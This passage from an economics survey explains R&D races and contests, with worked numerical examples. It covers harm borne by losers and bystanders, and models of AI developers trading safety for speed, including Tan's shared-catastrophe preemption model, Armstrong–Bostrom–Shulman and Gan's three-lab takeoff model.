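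The firm will switch to the unusual method if it costs nothing extra, but not if it costs 15 more, because the firm's own gain is only 12.5. The switch would also bring the rival 12.5, so the pair gives up a net gain of 10 when the firm doesn't switch. Dasgupta and Maskin proved that, for this reason, competing firms choose projects that are too similar. Their result holds only if unusual projects cost more or succeed less often. Otherwise, both firms and society would want the projects to be as different as possible. The result is therefore compatible with Bhattacharya and Mookherjee's finding that neither firms nor society prefers similarity for its own sake.

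Different teams often make the same discovery independently. The sociologist Robert Merton called such discoveries "multiples". Dasgupta and Maskin caution that multiples alone do not prove that projects are too similar, since some parallel research is worth paying for.

Firms can also crowd into the same problem. In an example from Hopenhayn and Squintani, two researchers choose between a more valuable problem and a less valuable one. Suppose solving them is worth 100 and 60, a researcher working alone has a 50 percent chance of solving either, and two working independently on the same problem have a 75 percent chance that at least one solves it. If both choose the more valuable problem, each expects 37.5, and one who switched would expect 30. Both therefore stay, and together they expect 75 instead of the 80 they would get by splitting up. Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that competition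 leads researchers to tackle good problems too soon.

*The road not taken* (Letina, 2016), however, finds that more intense competition increases the variety of research projects, while a merger reduces both variety and duplicated research.

### Why a firm that is behind gambles

Suppose firm A will finish in year 4 for certain. B's steady project would finish in year 5, so it is worth nothing. The gamble on year 3 or year 7 wins half the time and is worth 43. B would even accept a gamble on year 3 or year 15 at the same cost, although its average finish is four years later than the steady project's. Second place earns nothing, so finishing eleven years after A is no worse for B than finishing one year after.

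A has the opposite incentive as long as B stays with the steady project. A is then certain to win if it also stays steady. A gamble might let A win sooner, but it could also make A lose.

Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gave conditions under which the leader in a race with no fixed end chooses the safe technology and the firm behind chooses the risky one. Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, studied rivals who can change the spread of their progress but not its average. In their model, patient rivals take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead. Under a further condition, both take risks while neither is too far ahead, so one of them soon becomes dominant.

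Neither firm in Anderson and Cabral's model can quit. Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, lets firms drop out and lets the risky move change average progress as well as how much progress varies. In the basic version, only the current leader can win at any moment, so the follower has to overtake it first. The follower takes the risky move no matter how low its average return, but quits once it is too far behind. It stays in longer when the prize is larger relative to the cost of staying in. A firm is therefore most likely to gamble desperately when it is behind but still has some hope of catching up.

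The leader in Liu's model ignores a risky move that is worse on average than the safe one. If the risky move is somewhat better on average, the leader takes it only to drive out a follower that is close to quitting. If the risky move is much better, both firms take it throughout the race.

Followers also have a reason to avoid the leader's method. A firm that copies the leader tends to succeed and fail when the leader does, so it stays behind. In Cabral (2000), *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, the trailing firm therefore picks a less promising path, and on average the leader pulls further ahead. Dasgupta and Maskin's finding that projects are too similar comes from a model of evenly matched firms, so it may not apply to a race with a clear leader.

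These results depend on the follower getting little for losing. If B could earn a steady income by finishing second in year 5, a gamble that might delay it until year 15 would put some of that income at risk. A later section covers whether human subjects who fall behind gamble more.

### Stopping too early

A firm may also stop improving an invention too soon. In *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016), a firm that has made a breakthrough can patent it at once or keep improving it in secret. Suppose the invention is worth 100 now and would be worth 120 after another year's work, but there is a 25 percent chance that a rival will patent first and leave the firm with nothing. Waiting is then worth 90 on average, so the firm patents now.

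Firms can patent too late as well as too early. A firm that delays ignores what its rivals spend in the meantime on the same invention. It may also delay because it might not be around to build on the published invention, and so undervalues what others could do with it.

Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted their model to American seed breeding in the late 1980s, when four firms competed. They estimated that the best research time was 43 percent longer than the time firms took, and that the inventions firms patented had only 62 percent of the social value of the best ones. In the model, weakening patents until only two firms remained would have raised welfare by 46 percent, but weakening them while keeping all four would have raised it by only 5 percent. They could not observe how fast an invention's value grew, so they chose growth figures that roughly reproduced the industry's research times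 and returns.

### From spread to precaution

In models where firms choose the spread of their research outcomes, a gamble that goes badly leaves the firm with a late or poor result and often helps its rivals. When a firm skips safety tests, the bad outcome may be an accident that hurts other people. The argument for gambling applies to skipping tests only if the firm escapes part of that harm.

Suppose B is behind A as before, but can finish in year 3 instead of year 5 by skipping two years of tests. It would then win a prize worth 86 today. The untested product has a 30 percent chance of causing an accident, which would destroy the prize and do damage worth 400 today. If B has to pay for all the damage, it loses 60 on average by skipping the tests, so it runs them and accepts defeat. If B would go bankrupt after paying 50, it gains 45 on average by skipping them. B will skip the tests whenever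 it would pay less than about 200 of the damage.

Spread and harm can also move in opposite directions. A firm that is behind might gamble on an unproven design that turns out to be safer than the leader's. A leader that "plays safe" in Cabral's sense might keep using a predictable but dangerous method. If every firm uses the same method, a flaw in it may appear in all their products at once, so choosing similar projects could increase the danger even when each firm's results are highly predictable.

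## Adding harm to losers and bystanders

A firm can end a race worse off than it started, for example because the winner's product takes its existing customers. A race can also hurt people who never took part. How the harm affects the rivals' behavior depends on who bears it.

Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize of 100 in the lottery form of the contest. Without any harm, each spends 25. Now suppose the loser also suffers a loss of 50. If p is a rival's chance of winning and x is its spending, it expects

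p × 100 − (1 − p) × 50 − x = p × 150 − 50 − x

The 50 on the right stays the same whatever the rival does, so it affects no decision. The rest is the payoff in a contest for a prize of 150, in which each rival spends a quarter of the prize, or 37.5. Each wins half the time and expects to lose 12.5. Each still takes part, because if it stayed out, the other would certainly win and it would lose 50.

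If both rivals instead suffer a harm of 50 whoever wins, each expects p × 100 − 50 − x, and the best choice of x is the same as without the harm. As in the two-speed example, harm to bystanders doesn't change that choice either, unless somebody makes the rivals pay for it.

| Who bears a harm of 50 | Each rival spends | Each rival expects | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25 | 25 | 50 |
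| The loser | 37.5 | −12.5 | −25 |
| Both rivals, 50 each | 25 | −25 | −50 |
| Bystanders | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Bystanders, but the winner compensates them | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |

(The last column counts the prize as a gain to society and the spending as waste.)

Harm to the loser costs society 75, more than the harm itself, because the rivals spend another 25 trying to avoid it. If the winner has to pay compensation for the harm, winning is worth only 50, so the rivals spend less. But if the two rivals split the compensation equally, whoever won, each would go back to spending 25.

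### More rivals, and a date that matters

*Network Contest Games* (Boosey and Brown, 2022) shows that the same calculation works for any number of rivals in the lottery form if every loser suffers equally. With ten rivals, a prize of 100 and a harm of 50, each spends 13.5, for a total of 135. The earlier proof that average spending cannot exceed the prize assumed that a rival who spends nothing loses nothing. Here such a rival loses 50, so the limit on total spending rises to 150.

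The harm raises spending less if it comes only from particular rivals. If each of the ten firms suffers only when one of its two closest competitors wins, each spends 10, compared with 9 when losing does no harm.

In a patent race, harm to the loser also widens the gap between the firms' actual speed and the speed that would be best for them jointly. In the earlier example of Loury's race, a loss of 50 for the loser shortens two firms' average wait for the discovery from 2 years to 1.4, while the wait that would be best for the pair rises from 5.8 years to 9.2. The discovery is now worth only 50 to the pair, so they have less reason to want it soon, but each firm races harder because it now loses 50 if the other gets there first.

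### When effort changes the harm

Shared harm affects how much rivals spend when their effort makes the harm more likely. Suppose each unit that either rival spends in the lottery contest adds half a percentage point to the chance of an accident that costs each of them 50. Counting the expected harm to itself, a rival then faces a cost of 1.25 per unit of effort instead of 1, so each spends 20 instead of 25. Each still ignores the 0.25 of expected harm that every unit it spends imposes on the other.

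Baye, Kovenock and De Vries (2012), in *Contests with Rank-Order Spillovers*, solved a broad class of contests in which the highest effort wins and each rival's payoff may depend on both efforts. Their formulas give these results for a prize of 100:

| Harm | Each spends on average | Each expects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 |
| The loser suffers a fixed 50 | 75 | −50 |
| Each unit of effort costs the other rival 0.5, win or lose | 50 | −25 |
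| Each unit of effort costs the other rival 0.5, but only if it loses | 59 | −30 |
| Each unit of effort costs both rivals 0.5, win or lose | 33 | −17 |

A rival spends less when its own effort hurts it, as in the last row. It spends more when losing to a strong opponent hurts more than losing to a weak one, as it might in an arms race. If the opponent's effort hurts the rival equally whether it wins or loses, the rival can't reduce that harm and behaves as if there were none.

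Baye and colleagues also cover rivals who each try to maximize their lead over the other. Each counts the other's gain as its own loss, so a prize of 100 works like a prize of 200, and the two together spend 200 on average. All these results require that there are exactly two rivals, that they know each other's payoffs and follow the same strategy, and that effects rise in proportion to effort.

### Caring who wins

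Losers often care which rival beats them. Linster (1993), in *A Generalized Model of Rent-Seeking Behavior*, extended Tullock's contest to include this by giving each contestant a list of values, one for every possible winner. Tullock's original model is the special case in which a contestant gets nothing from anyone else's victory. If effort has a constant unit cost and at least one contestant cares who wins, a set of equations can be solved to find how much each contestant spends.

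Suppose three firms compete to set an industry standard worth 100 to the winner. A and C have incompatible designs, and each loses 50 if the other wins. B's design works with both, so B neither harms the others by winning nor is harmed if one of them wins. The three firms together do best if B wins. In the lottery form, A and C spend 32 each and B spends 16, so B wins one time in five.

If the highest spender always wins, B never does. *Extremism Drives Out Moderation* (Klose and Kovenock, 2012) proves that in such a contest the two rivals with the most to fear from each other do all the spending. Here A and C each spend 75 on average, and B stays out because any amount worth spending would be unlikely to beat both of them. Adding more firms like B would not change this. The proof assumes that all rivals know how much each outcome is worth to the others, that each prefers its own win to any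 other outcome, and that hostility is mutual, meaning that A would pay as much to beat B as B would pay to beat A.

Klose and Kovenock show in *The All-Pay Auction with Complete Information and Identity-Dependent Externalities* that when these fears are small, the usual equilibrium of the all-pay auction survives, with only two rivals active. When the fears are larger, there can be several equilibria with different payoffs, and identical rivals may receive unequal payoffs. A model of three or more rivals who care strongly about who wins may therefore not give a single prediction.

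### Paying to keep a rival from winning

Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, asked how much a seller can earn when each buyer is harmed if another buyer gets the item. Suppose a weapon is worth 100 to each of two countries, and each loses 50 if the other gets it. The seller can charge either country up to 150 by threatening to give the weapon to the other if it refuses. The price covers the weapon's value plus the harm avoided. The incumbent in the earlier bidding example would pay 80 for a patent for the same reason, with 40 for the extra profit and 40 to protect the profit it already had.

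If each country would instead lose 150 when the other got the weapon, the seller does best by selling to nobody. It can charge each country 150 for not selling to the other, or 300 in total, while a sale would bring in only 250. Jehiel and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the harm each buyer would do to the others exceeds what the weapon is worth to that buyer.

They had in mind Ukraine, which inherited a large nuclear arsenal when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the weapons but feared they would spread. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling them.

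The result requires a single object, a seller who can commit to carrying out threats, and buyers who cannot avoid the harm by refusing to deal. In the basic version, the seller also knows what each buyer stands to gain and lose. If buyers privately know the weapon's value to them and the harm they would do with it, the seller can still profit from their fears, but it may sell when no sale would be better for everyone, or refuse to sell when a sale would be better.

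In a contest, the same fears lead rivals to spend resources that no seller receives. Also, no one can take payment from both rivals and withdraw the prize, even when both would prefer that.

### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, is about harm that both sides suffer no matter who wins. Two states are competing to deploy AGI. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the state that deploys first and nothing to the other, deployment costs 20, and the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If it isn't safe, the resulting disaster does D of harm to each state.

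The first state to deploy expects a payoff of 80 − 20 − 0.2 × D. The other state expects −0.2 × D, because holding back gives it no protection.

| Cost of disaster to each state (D) | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 400 | −20 | −80 | 60 |
| 800 | −100 | −160 | 60 |

The cost of the disaster cancels out when a state compares the two options. If D is 400, a state that deploys first expects to lose 20, but it prefers this to the loss of 80 it expects if its rival deploys first. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the suicide region. Here it runs from 25 to 125, and if D rises to 800 it extends to 225. Tan concludes that a larger disaster makes states willing to deploy at a loss in more cases and does not deter the race.

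The comparison assumes that if one state holds back, the other will deploy at the same moment and with the same chance of success. Tan defends this by saying that the race is already under way, so each state should take its rival's acceleration as given. But the formulas cannot show that a rival would go ahead, and a state that expects its rival to hold back faces a different choice.

Suppose that D is 400, that both states get 0 if neither deploys, and that if both try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first:

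| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −80, −20 |
| A deploys | −20, −80 | −50, −50 |

A should deploy if it expects B to deploy, and wait if it expects B to wait. Both waiting is therefore an equilibrium, as in the second version of the two-speed example. This is true throughout the suicide region, because the region consists of the cases in which going first is better than going second but worse than no deployment at all.

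The size of the disaster now matters a great deal. If D is 400, A should wait when it thinks the chance that B will deploy is below 40 percent. If D is 800, that threshold rises to 77 percent. A larger disaster can also make a pause possible where a smaller one would not. If the prize is 150 and D is 400, deploying alone brings a gain of 20, so each state will deploy whatever it expects the other to do. If D is 800, deploying alone brings a loss of 60, and both states can wait. Tan cites a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which similarly found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from AI that departs from its makers' intentions exceeds the first mover's advantage.

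Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail and predicts that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race by itself. Both predictions depend on the assumption about the rival. A warning shot that raised both states' estimates of D would give each state more reason to wait, unless that state was already nearly sure the other would deploy.

Cancellation also fails if the rival would deploy with a different chance of success. With D at 400 and a prize of 100, A does better by letting B go first if B's system is more than 95 percent likely to be safe, whether because B is more careful or because it would take longer. With D at 800, the threshold falls to 87.5 percent. But if D is 400 and B's chance is only 70 percent, A's advantage from going first rises from 60 to 100, and a larger disaster would raise it further. Tan calls the extra 40 a "saviour premium" and suggests it explains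 why the heads of some AI companies say they must race to keep less careful rivals from winning. Since the premium depends on each side's beliefs, both sides can feel it at once, even though they cannot both be the more careful one. These chances are fixed here, but in a later section developers can improve them by taking more care.

Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff. If holding back keeps the peace, a country that does not attack avoids the disaster, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The cases differ in whether one side's restraint prevents the harm, which can also vary between kinds of AI disaster. An accident that only the leading developer's system can cause will not happen while that developer waits, unless somebody else catches up.

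A penalty that only the deploying state pays does not cancel either. In Tan's formula, the state pays only if its system turns out to be unsafe. Removing the advantage of 60 then takes a penalty of 300, and deterring every deployment that would lower the two states' combined payoff takes twice D, or 800. Tan admits that nobody could put up such a sum against a global catastrophe. But in the scheme Tan proposes, a developer deposits money beforehand and loses it if it deploys without a safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Because that loss is certain, a deposit of 60 would remove the advantage, and 160 would deter every deployment that lowers the combined payoff.

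Even the higher of these targets leaves out harm to bystanders. Tan's "social planner" adds up only the payoffs of the two competing states, and that total is highest if they deploy only when the prize is worth at least 225. If the disaster would also do 5,000 worth of harm to the rest of the world, the prize would have to be worth at least 1,475 to justify the risk when everyone's payoffs are counted.

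## Adding a choice between speed and safety: the AI race models

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, states choose whether to deploy AGI but cannot make it safer by taking more care. In AI race models with a safety choice, developers can take more care, but this slows them down. The prospect of a worse disaster does restrain them in these models, though less than it would if they acted together.

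### A small model

Suppose n firms compete for a prize V, and each cuts its precaution by a fraction u. A firm's chance of winning is its cut divided by the sum of all the firms' cuts, as in the lottery form of a contest. The winner's project fails with probability equal to the winner's u. If the project succeeds, the winner gets V, but if it fails, nobody gets the prize and every firm loses D.

Suppose all the firms have cut the same fraction u, and one of them considers cutting slightly more. This has two effects:

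- Its chance of winning rises by (n − 1) / (n² × u) per unit of extra cutting. Winning instead of a rival is worth (1 − u) × V. D plays no part here, because the rival's project was just as likely to fail.
- The firm was already going to win 1/n of the time. In those cases its project is now more likely to fail, which would cost it V + D.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

(1 − u) × V × (n − 1) / (n² × u) = (V + D) / n

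Solving for u gives

u = (n − 1) × V / ((n − 1) × V + n × (V + D))

For two firms and a prize of 100:

| Cost of failure to each firm (D) | Each firm cuts | Each firm expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33 |
| 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 900 | 5% | 5 |

A rule that applied to every firm would set u as low as possible. One firm wins either way, so cuts that every firm matches add danger without changing anyone's chance of winning. With almost no cutting, each firm would expect almost 50, whatever the size of D.

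When D rises from 100 to 900, the chance of failure falls by about three quarters, but each firm's expected loss from D rises from 20 to 43. As D grows without limit, the firms' expected payoffs fall towards zero. Expected losses from D then use up the whole value of the prize, as spending can in a contest.

How much the firms cut also depends on who bears the loss. If only the firm whose project fails loses the 100, each firm cuts 17 percent instead of 20, because winning exposes a firm to a loss it would avoid by coming second. If only bystanders lose, each firm cuts 33 percent, as when D is zero. Firms also cut more when the contest is more decisive. If the chance of winning depends on the square of each firm's cutting, as in a Tullock contest with R = 2, each of two firms cuts 50 percent instead of 33 when D is zero.

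The firms in this model can get ahead only by cutting precaution. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), firms instead buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and a disaster harms every firm. The parameter θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

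Suppose performance, and safety at a given level of performance, each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them. If a firm quadruples the computing power it devotes to each, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41 percent when θ is 0.5 and fall by 29 percent when θ is 1.5. For identical firms, cheaper computing power therefore makes the race more dangerous only if θ is above 1. θ can also be negative, for example if customers refuse to buy unsafe self-driving cars. Jensen and colleagues also find that a small subsidy to one firm can increase the danger, while a very large one makes a disaster unlikely because the firm no longer has to worry about its rivals.

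### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

In the model that started this literature, by Armstrong and colleagues, teams can also win by being better at building AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

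A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams, ranging from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is 0.3 ahead of the second. To catch up, the second team must choose a safety level 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s and the enmity between teams is e, the second team gets s − 0.3 by catching up and winning, and (1 − e) × s by letting the leader win. These are equal when s = 0.3 / e, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With e at 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With e at 0.5, its safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. In general, the winner's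 safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Sharing the prize works like reducing enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a promise by firms to donate part of any enormous profit from AI. Suppose enmity, e, is 1, the lead is 0.3, and the winner gives away half its profit to causes that every firm values half as much as its own profit. The winner's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.45. Its expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.34 despite the donation, because a disaster is less likely. The loser's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.11. Firms can gain from such a promise, but each must trust the others to keep it. Bova and colleagues suggest that it take effect only if every competitor signs.

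### What teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ / (e × n). If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x / (1 + e × (n − 1)). If all capabilities are public, the lead determines the winner's safety, as above. In all three situations, safety can't exceed 1.

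Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Range of capability (μ) and enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 0.5, e = 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A small μ makes the race more dangerous because precaution then affects who wins more than skill does. When μ is 0.5, the least capable team can beat the most capable one by cutting its own precaution in half.

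Teams that know their position can adjust their risk to it. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, so the danger is greatest when even the best team is weak. If all capabilities are public, the danger is greatest when the top two teams are close in capability. When μ is large, the top two teams are more likely to be close than all the teams are to be weak, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge.

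Keeping all the teams ignorant is never more dangerous than letting them know more, but the last row of the table shows that making private knowledge public can reduce the danger when enmity and μ are both low. The paper's abstract is therefore too strong when it says that the more teams know, the greater the danger.

The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, instead use a logit rule, under which a lead improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Public knowledge is then more dangerous than private knowledge only if the race is highly decisive. In their example, public knowledge becomes more dangerous at a decisiveness of 6, where a team with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time.

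Public knowledge of the rivals' positions does the most harm when two rivals are level and a small cut in safety could decide the race. Luck makes such a cut less useful, so both rivals become more careful. Luck has less effect on rivals who don't know each other's positions, because each expects the other to be some distance ahead or behind.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also model the case where the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster, for example because both sides run dangerous tests during the race. Each side then takes less precaution, because part of the benefit goes to its rival. In the most extreme case, the loser's precaution matters as much as the winner's and losing is as bad as a disaster. Rivals who don't know anyone's capability, including their own, then choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's precaution mattered, unless they would otherwise have been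 fully safe.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse for a team than the success of a rival it hates. Roussel and colleagues' race-or-pause model removes this limit. If one state is well ahead, the disaster may be bad enough to make the leader pause but not its rival, which races in the hope of overtaking it. Pausing makes sense in more cases when there is greater uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, because neither state can be confident of winning by racing.

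### Gan's three labs

Gan models the race with specific dates and probabilities. The model follows three labs through a takeoff period that ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research gets 5 percent, and each lab chooses a fixed share for capability research, so precaution in this model means going slower.

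Danger comes both from the systems in use and from each step to a more capable system. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. Delay helps because safety knowledge keeps accumulating, and a year of safety research cuts the disaster rate at every later level of capability by 64 percent. But delay also means the labs spend longer using systems that are already dangerous.

Gan adds up the monthly disaster rates over the whole period to get a total, H. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the constant 2.718. For racing labs, H is 1.39, so the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If all three labs took a month longer, H would fall by about 0.0825 and the chance of catastrophe to about 73 percent. Gan expresses this drop in H by saying that a month of delay is worth 8.25 percent at racing speed.

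For a single lab, arriving a month earlier brings two benefits:

- It receives its payoff sooner. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, this is worth 0.25 percent.
- Its chance of winning the prize rises from 33 to 35 percent. The prize is half of what the three labs have at stake, so this raises the lab's expected payoff by 2.5 percent.

The total benefit is 2.75 percent. However, each lab causes only a third of the industry's danger, so when it slows down alone by a month, H falls by only a third as much as when all three do. A lab will therefore accept another month of delay only if a month taken by all three would lower H by at least 3 × 2.75, or 8.25 percent. Gan calls this figure the lab's hurdle. With N labs it is

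hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything at stake, and κ is the contest's decisiveness. Here κ is 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

The 8.25 has three parts. Discounting accounts for 0.25, which a common rule for all the labs would also include. Another 0.5 arises because each lab ignores two thirds of the danger when it weighs the benefit of arriving sooner. The contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5.

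### Why the contest explains 91 percent or 39 percent

The labs slow down until another month of delay is worth no more than their hurdle. Removing the contest, the uncounted danger or both gives these results:

| What drives the labs, besides discounting | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and uncounted danger (the race) | 8.25 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
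| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Uncounted danger only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent under racing and 6 percent under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. The share of the gap closed by removing the contest depends on the order of the changes. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap, lowering the chance from 75 to 12 percent. If each lab first has to count all the danger it causes, the chance falls to 33 percent. Removing the contest then lowers it to 6 percent, which closes only 39 percent of the gap.

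The effects of the two forces multiply. The contest adds 2.5 percent to what a lab gains from a month, and ignoring two thirds of the danger triples that to 7.5 percent. Removing either force also removes their joint effect, so the joint effect is attributed to whichever force is removed first. The 65 percent average that Gan reports splits this joint effect between them by convention, so it doesn't measure how much danger the contest causes by itself. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the contest explains either 69 or 20 percent of the gap, depending on which force is removed first.

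The common rule nearly halts capability research. Development still finishes in 69 months because computing power doubles every six months, growing almost 3,000-fold in that time. If the rule could delay the labs by at most a year, for example because it didn't cover a rival, the best possible result would be a 30-month takeoff with a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

One lab can achieve much less alone. If it slows to the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent.

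### Publishing every finding

If every lab publishes all its findings about capability as soon as it makes them, no lab can get ahead, so speed no longer helps anyone win the prize. Each lab also has to count all the danger, because bringing its own arrival forward by a month now brings everyone's forward, which adds the whole industry's danger for that month instead of a third of it. The month is still worth only 0.25 percent to the lab, so its hurdle is the same as under the common rule. Removing the contest without sharing findings would leave the hurdle three times as high.

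This resembles Doraszelski's race with free copying, but in that race each firm also hoped the other would pay for the research. Gan leaves out that motive by assuming that research affects a lab only through danger and timing. If labs also had to pay for research, those that published everything would go more slowly than was best for them as a group.

Real publication would be less prompt and less complete than in Gan's model. A lab that published three months late would keep a three-month lead, and any research it kept secret would bring back the race. The model also leaves out the possibility that rivals abroad could use the published findings.

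*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a narrower use of the same idea. Companies would have to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research and publish nearly all of the code and results. A company that used this share for capability research would pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors. But companies might avoid using their best methods in work they had to publish, which could make the safety research less useful.

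### The racing speed is an input

The 18 months that racing labs take to finish and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe are inputs to Gan's model rather than predictions from it. Gan took both from AI Futures Project, whose forecasters gave them "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be. The 50 percent research share is also an input, because Gan fitted the contest's decisiveness to produce it.

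The contest's 7.5 percent is therefore what remains of the 8.25 percent needed to produce the assumed speed after subtracting the 0.75 percent that discounting and uncounted danger explain. The 7.5 percent would also include anything else that makes labs hurry, such as pressure from investors or a belief that the danger is small. The speed is also sensitive to the fitted value. If the contest were half as decisive, the labs would put 8 percent of their computing power into capability research and take 29 months. If it were twice as decisive, they would put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and take less than 15 months.

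Half is a plausible share. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing power in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025. These figures include some safety research, and they do not show how much the labs would spend if they had no rivals.

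Such a share can sometimes be explained without the contest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and uncounted danger are enough to push labs past 50 percent. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, which is below that threshold. But those estimates do not assume a rapid takeoff, so the right figure for this model is probably higher.

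The case for delay depends on safety research. If the labs learned nothing about safety as time passed, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause at the start of takeoff would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The 40 percent comes from AI Futures Project, which offered it as an example of what government limits on risk might achieve, and Gan assumes that a pause would have the same effect.

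### When safety does not come out of speed

The results of Gan's race model are about excessive speed. The model can't show whether competition makes labs cut safety research, because every lab in it devotes a fixed 5 percent of its computing power to that research. Labs that were free to choose would increase that share, because the model gives them no income from serving customers during takeoff.

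More safety research also leads the labs to go faster. If safety research were a quarter more productive, the labs would raise their capability research from 50 to 61 percent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 66 percent. If they kept their speed, it would fall to 63 percent. Gan makes a similar point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits, which could reduce the danger, but it sets no limit on speed.

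The companion paper on computing power drops the assumption that safety must compete with speed. In its model of a single lab under a regulator, computing power for safety research can come from customers instead of from capability research. Gan finds that if customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during takeoff, and the lab does most of the extra safety research early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent while takeoff still lasts 18 months. A lab that made this change would lose sales but would not fall behind in the race.

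## Changing the number of rivals

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the race to AGI becomes more dangerous as more firms join it. A year earlier, one of those colleagues, Polborn, had found in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) that recklessness is worst with two competitors and eases as others join. The results differ because the two papers make different assumptions about whose carelessness causes a disaster.

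If n rivals are level in the lottery form of a contest and one of them raises its effort by 1 percent, its chance of winning rises by (n − 1)/n² percentage points, which is 0.25 for two rivals, 0.22 for three and 0.19 for four. The same holds if rivals compete by cutting precaution, so each additional rival beyond two weakens the temptation to cut corners. The race becomes safer only if the harm that a firm expects from its own carelessness does not shrink faster than this gain in its chance of winning.

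In the small model of the previous section, adding rivals shrinks a firm's expected loss from cutting precaution faster than it shrinks the gain. Only the winner's project can fail, so a firm's cuts matter only if it wins, which happens half the time with two firms and a quarter of the time with four. The gain is proportional to (n − 1)/n² and the expected loss to 1/n, so the ratio of gain to loss is proportional to (n − 1)/n, which rises with n. If the prize is worth 100 and a failure costs every firm 100, each firm cuts its precaution by 20 percent with two firms, 25 percent with three and 27 percent with four. Adding teams can also increase the danger in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. When no team knows any team's capability, μ is 2 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is zero with two teams and 50 percent with four.

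### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Adding a date and a fixed pool of resources to the small model is enough to reproduce the main results of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

Suppose the firms share a pool of resources equally, and each divides its portion between speed and safety. If the whole pool went into speed, AGI would take one year on average. If a fifth of the pool went into speed, it would take five years. The chance that AGI causes a disaster equals the share of the winner's resources that went into speed. AGI is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 100 if there is a disaster, and the interest rate is 5 percent.

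| Firms | Chance of disaster | Average wait (years) | Value of reaching AGI to each firm | Chance of disaster with a tenth of the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 8.6 | 77 | 21% |
| 2 | 21% | 4.7 | 18 | 24% |
| 3 | 25% | 4.0 | 0 | 25% |
| 4 | 27% | 3.7 | −8 | 26% |
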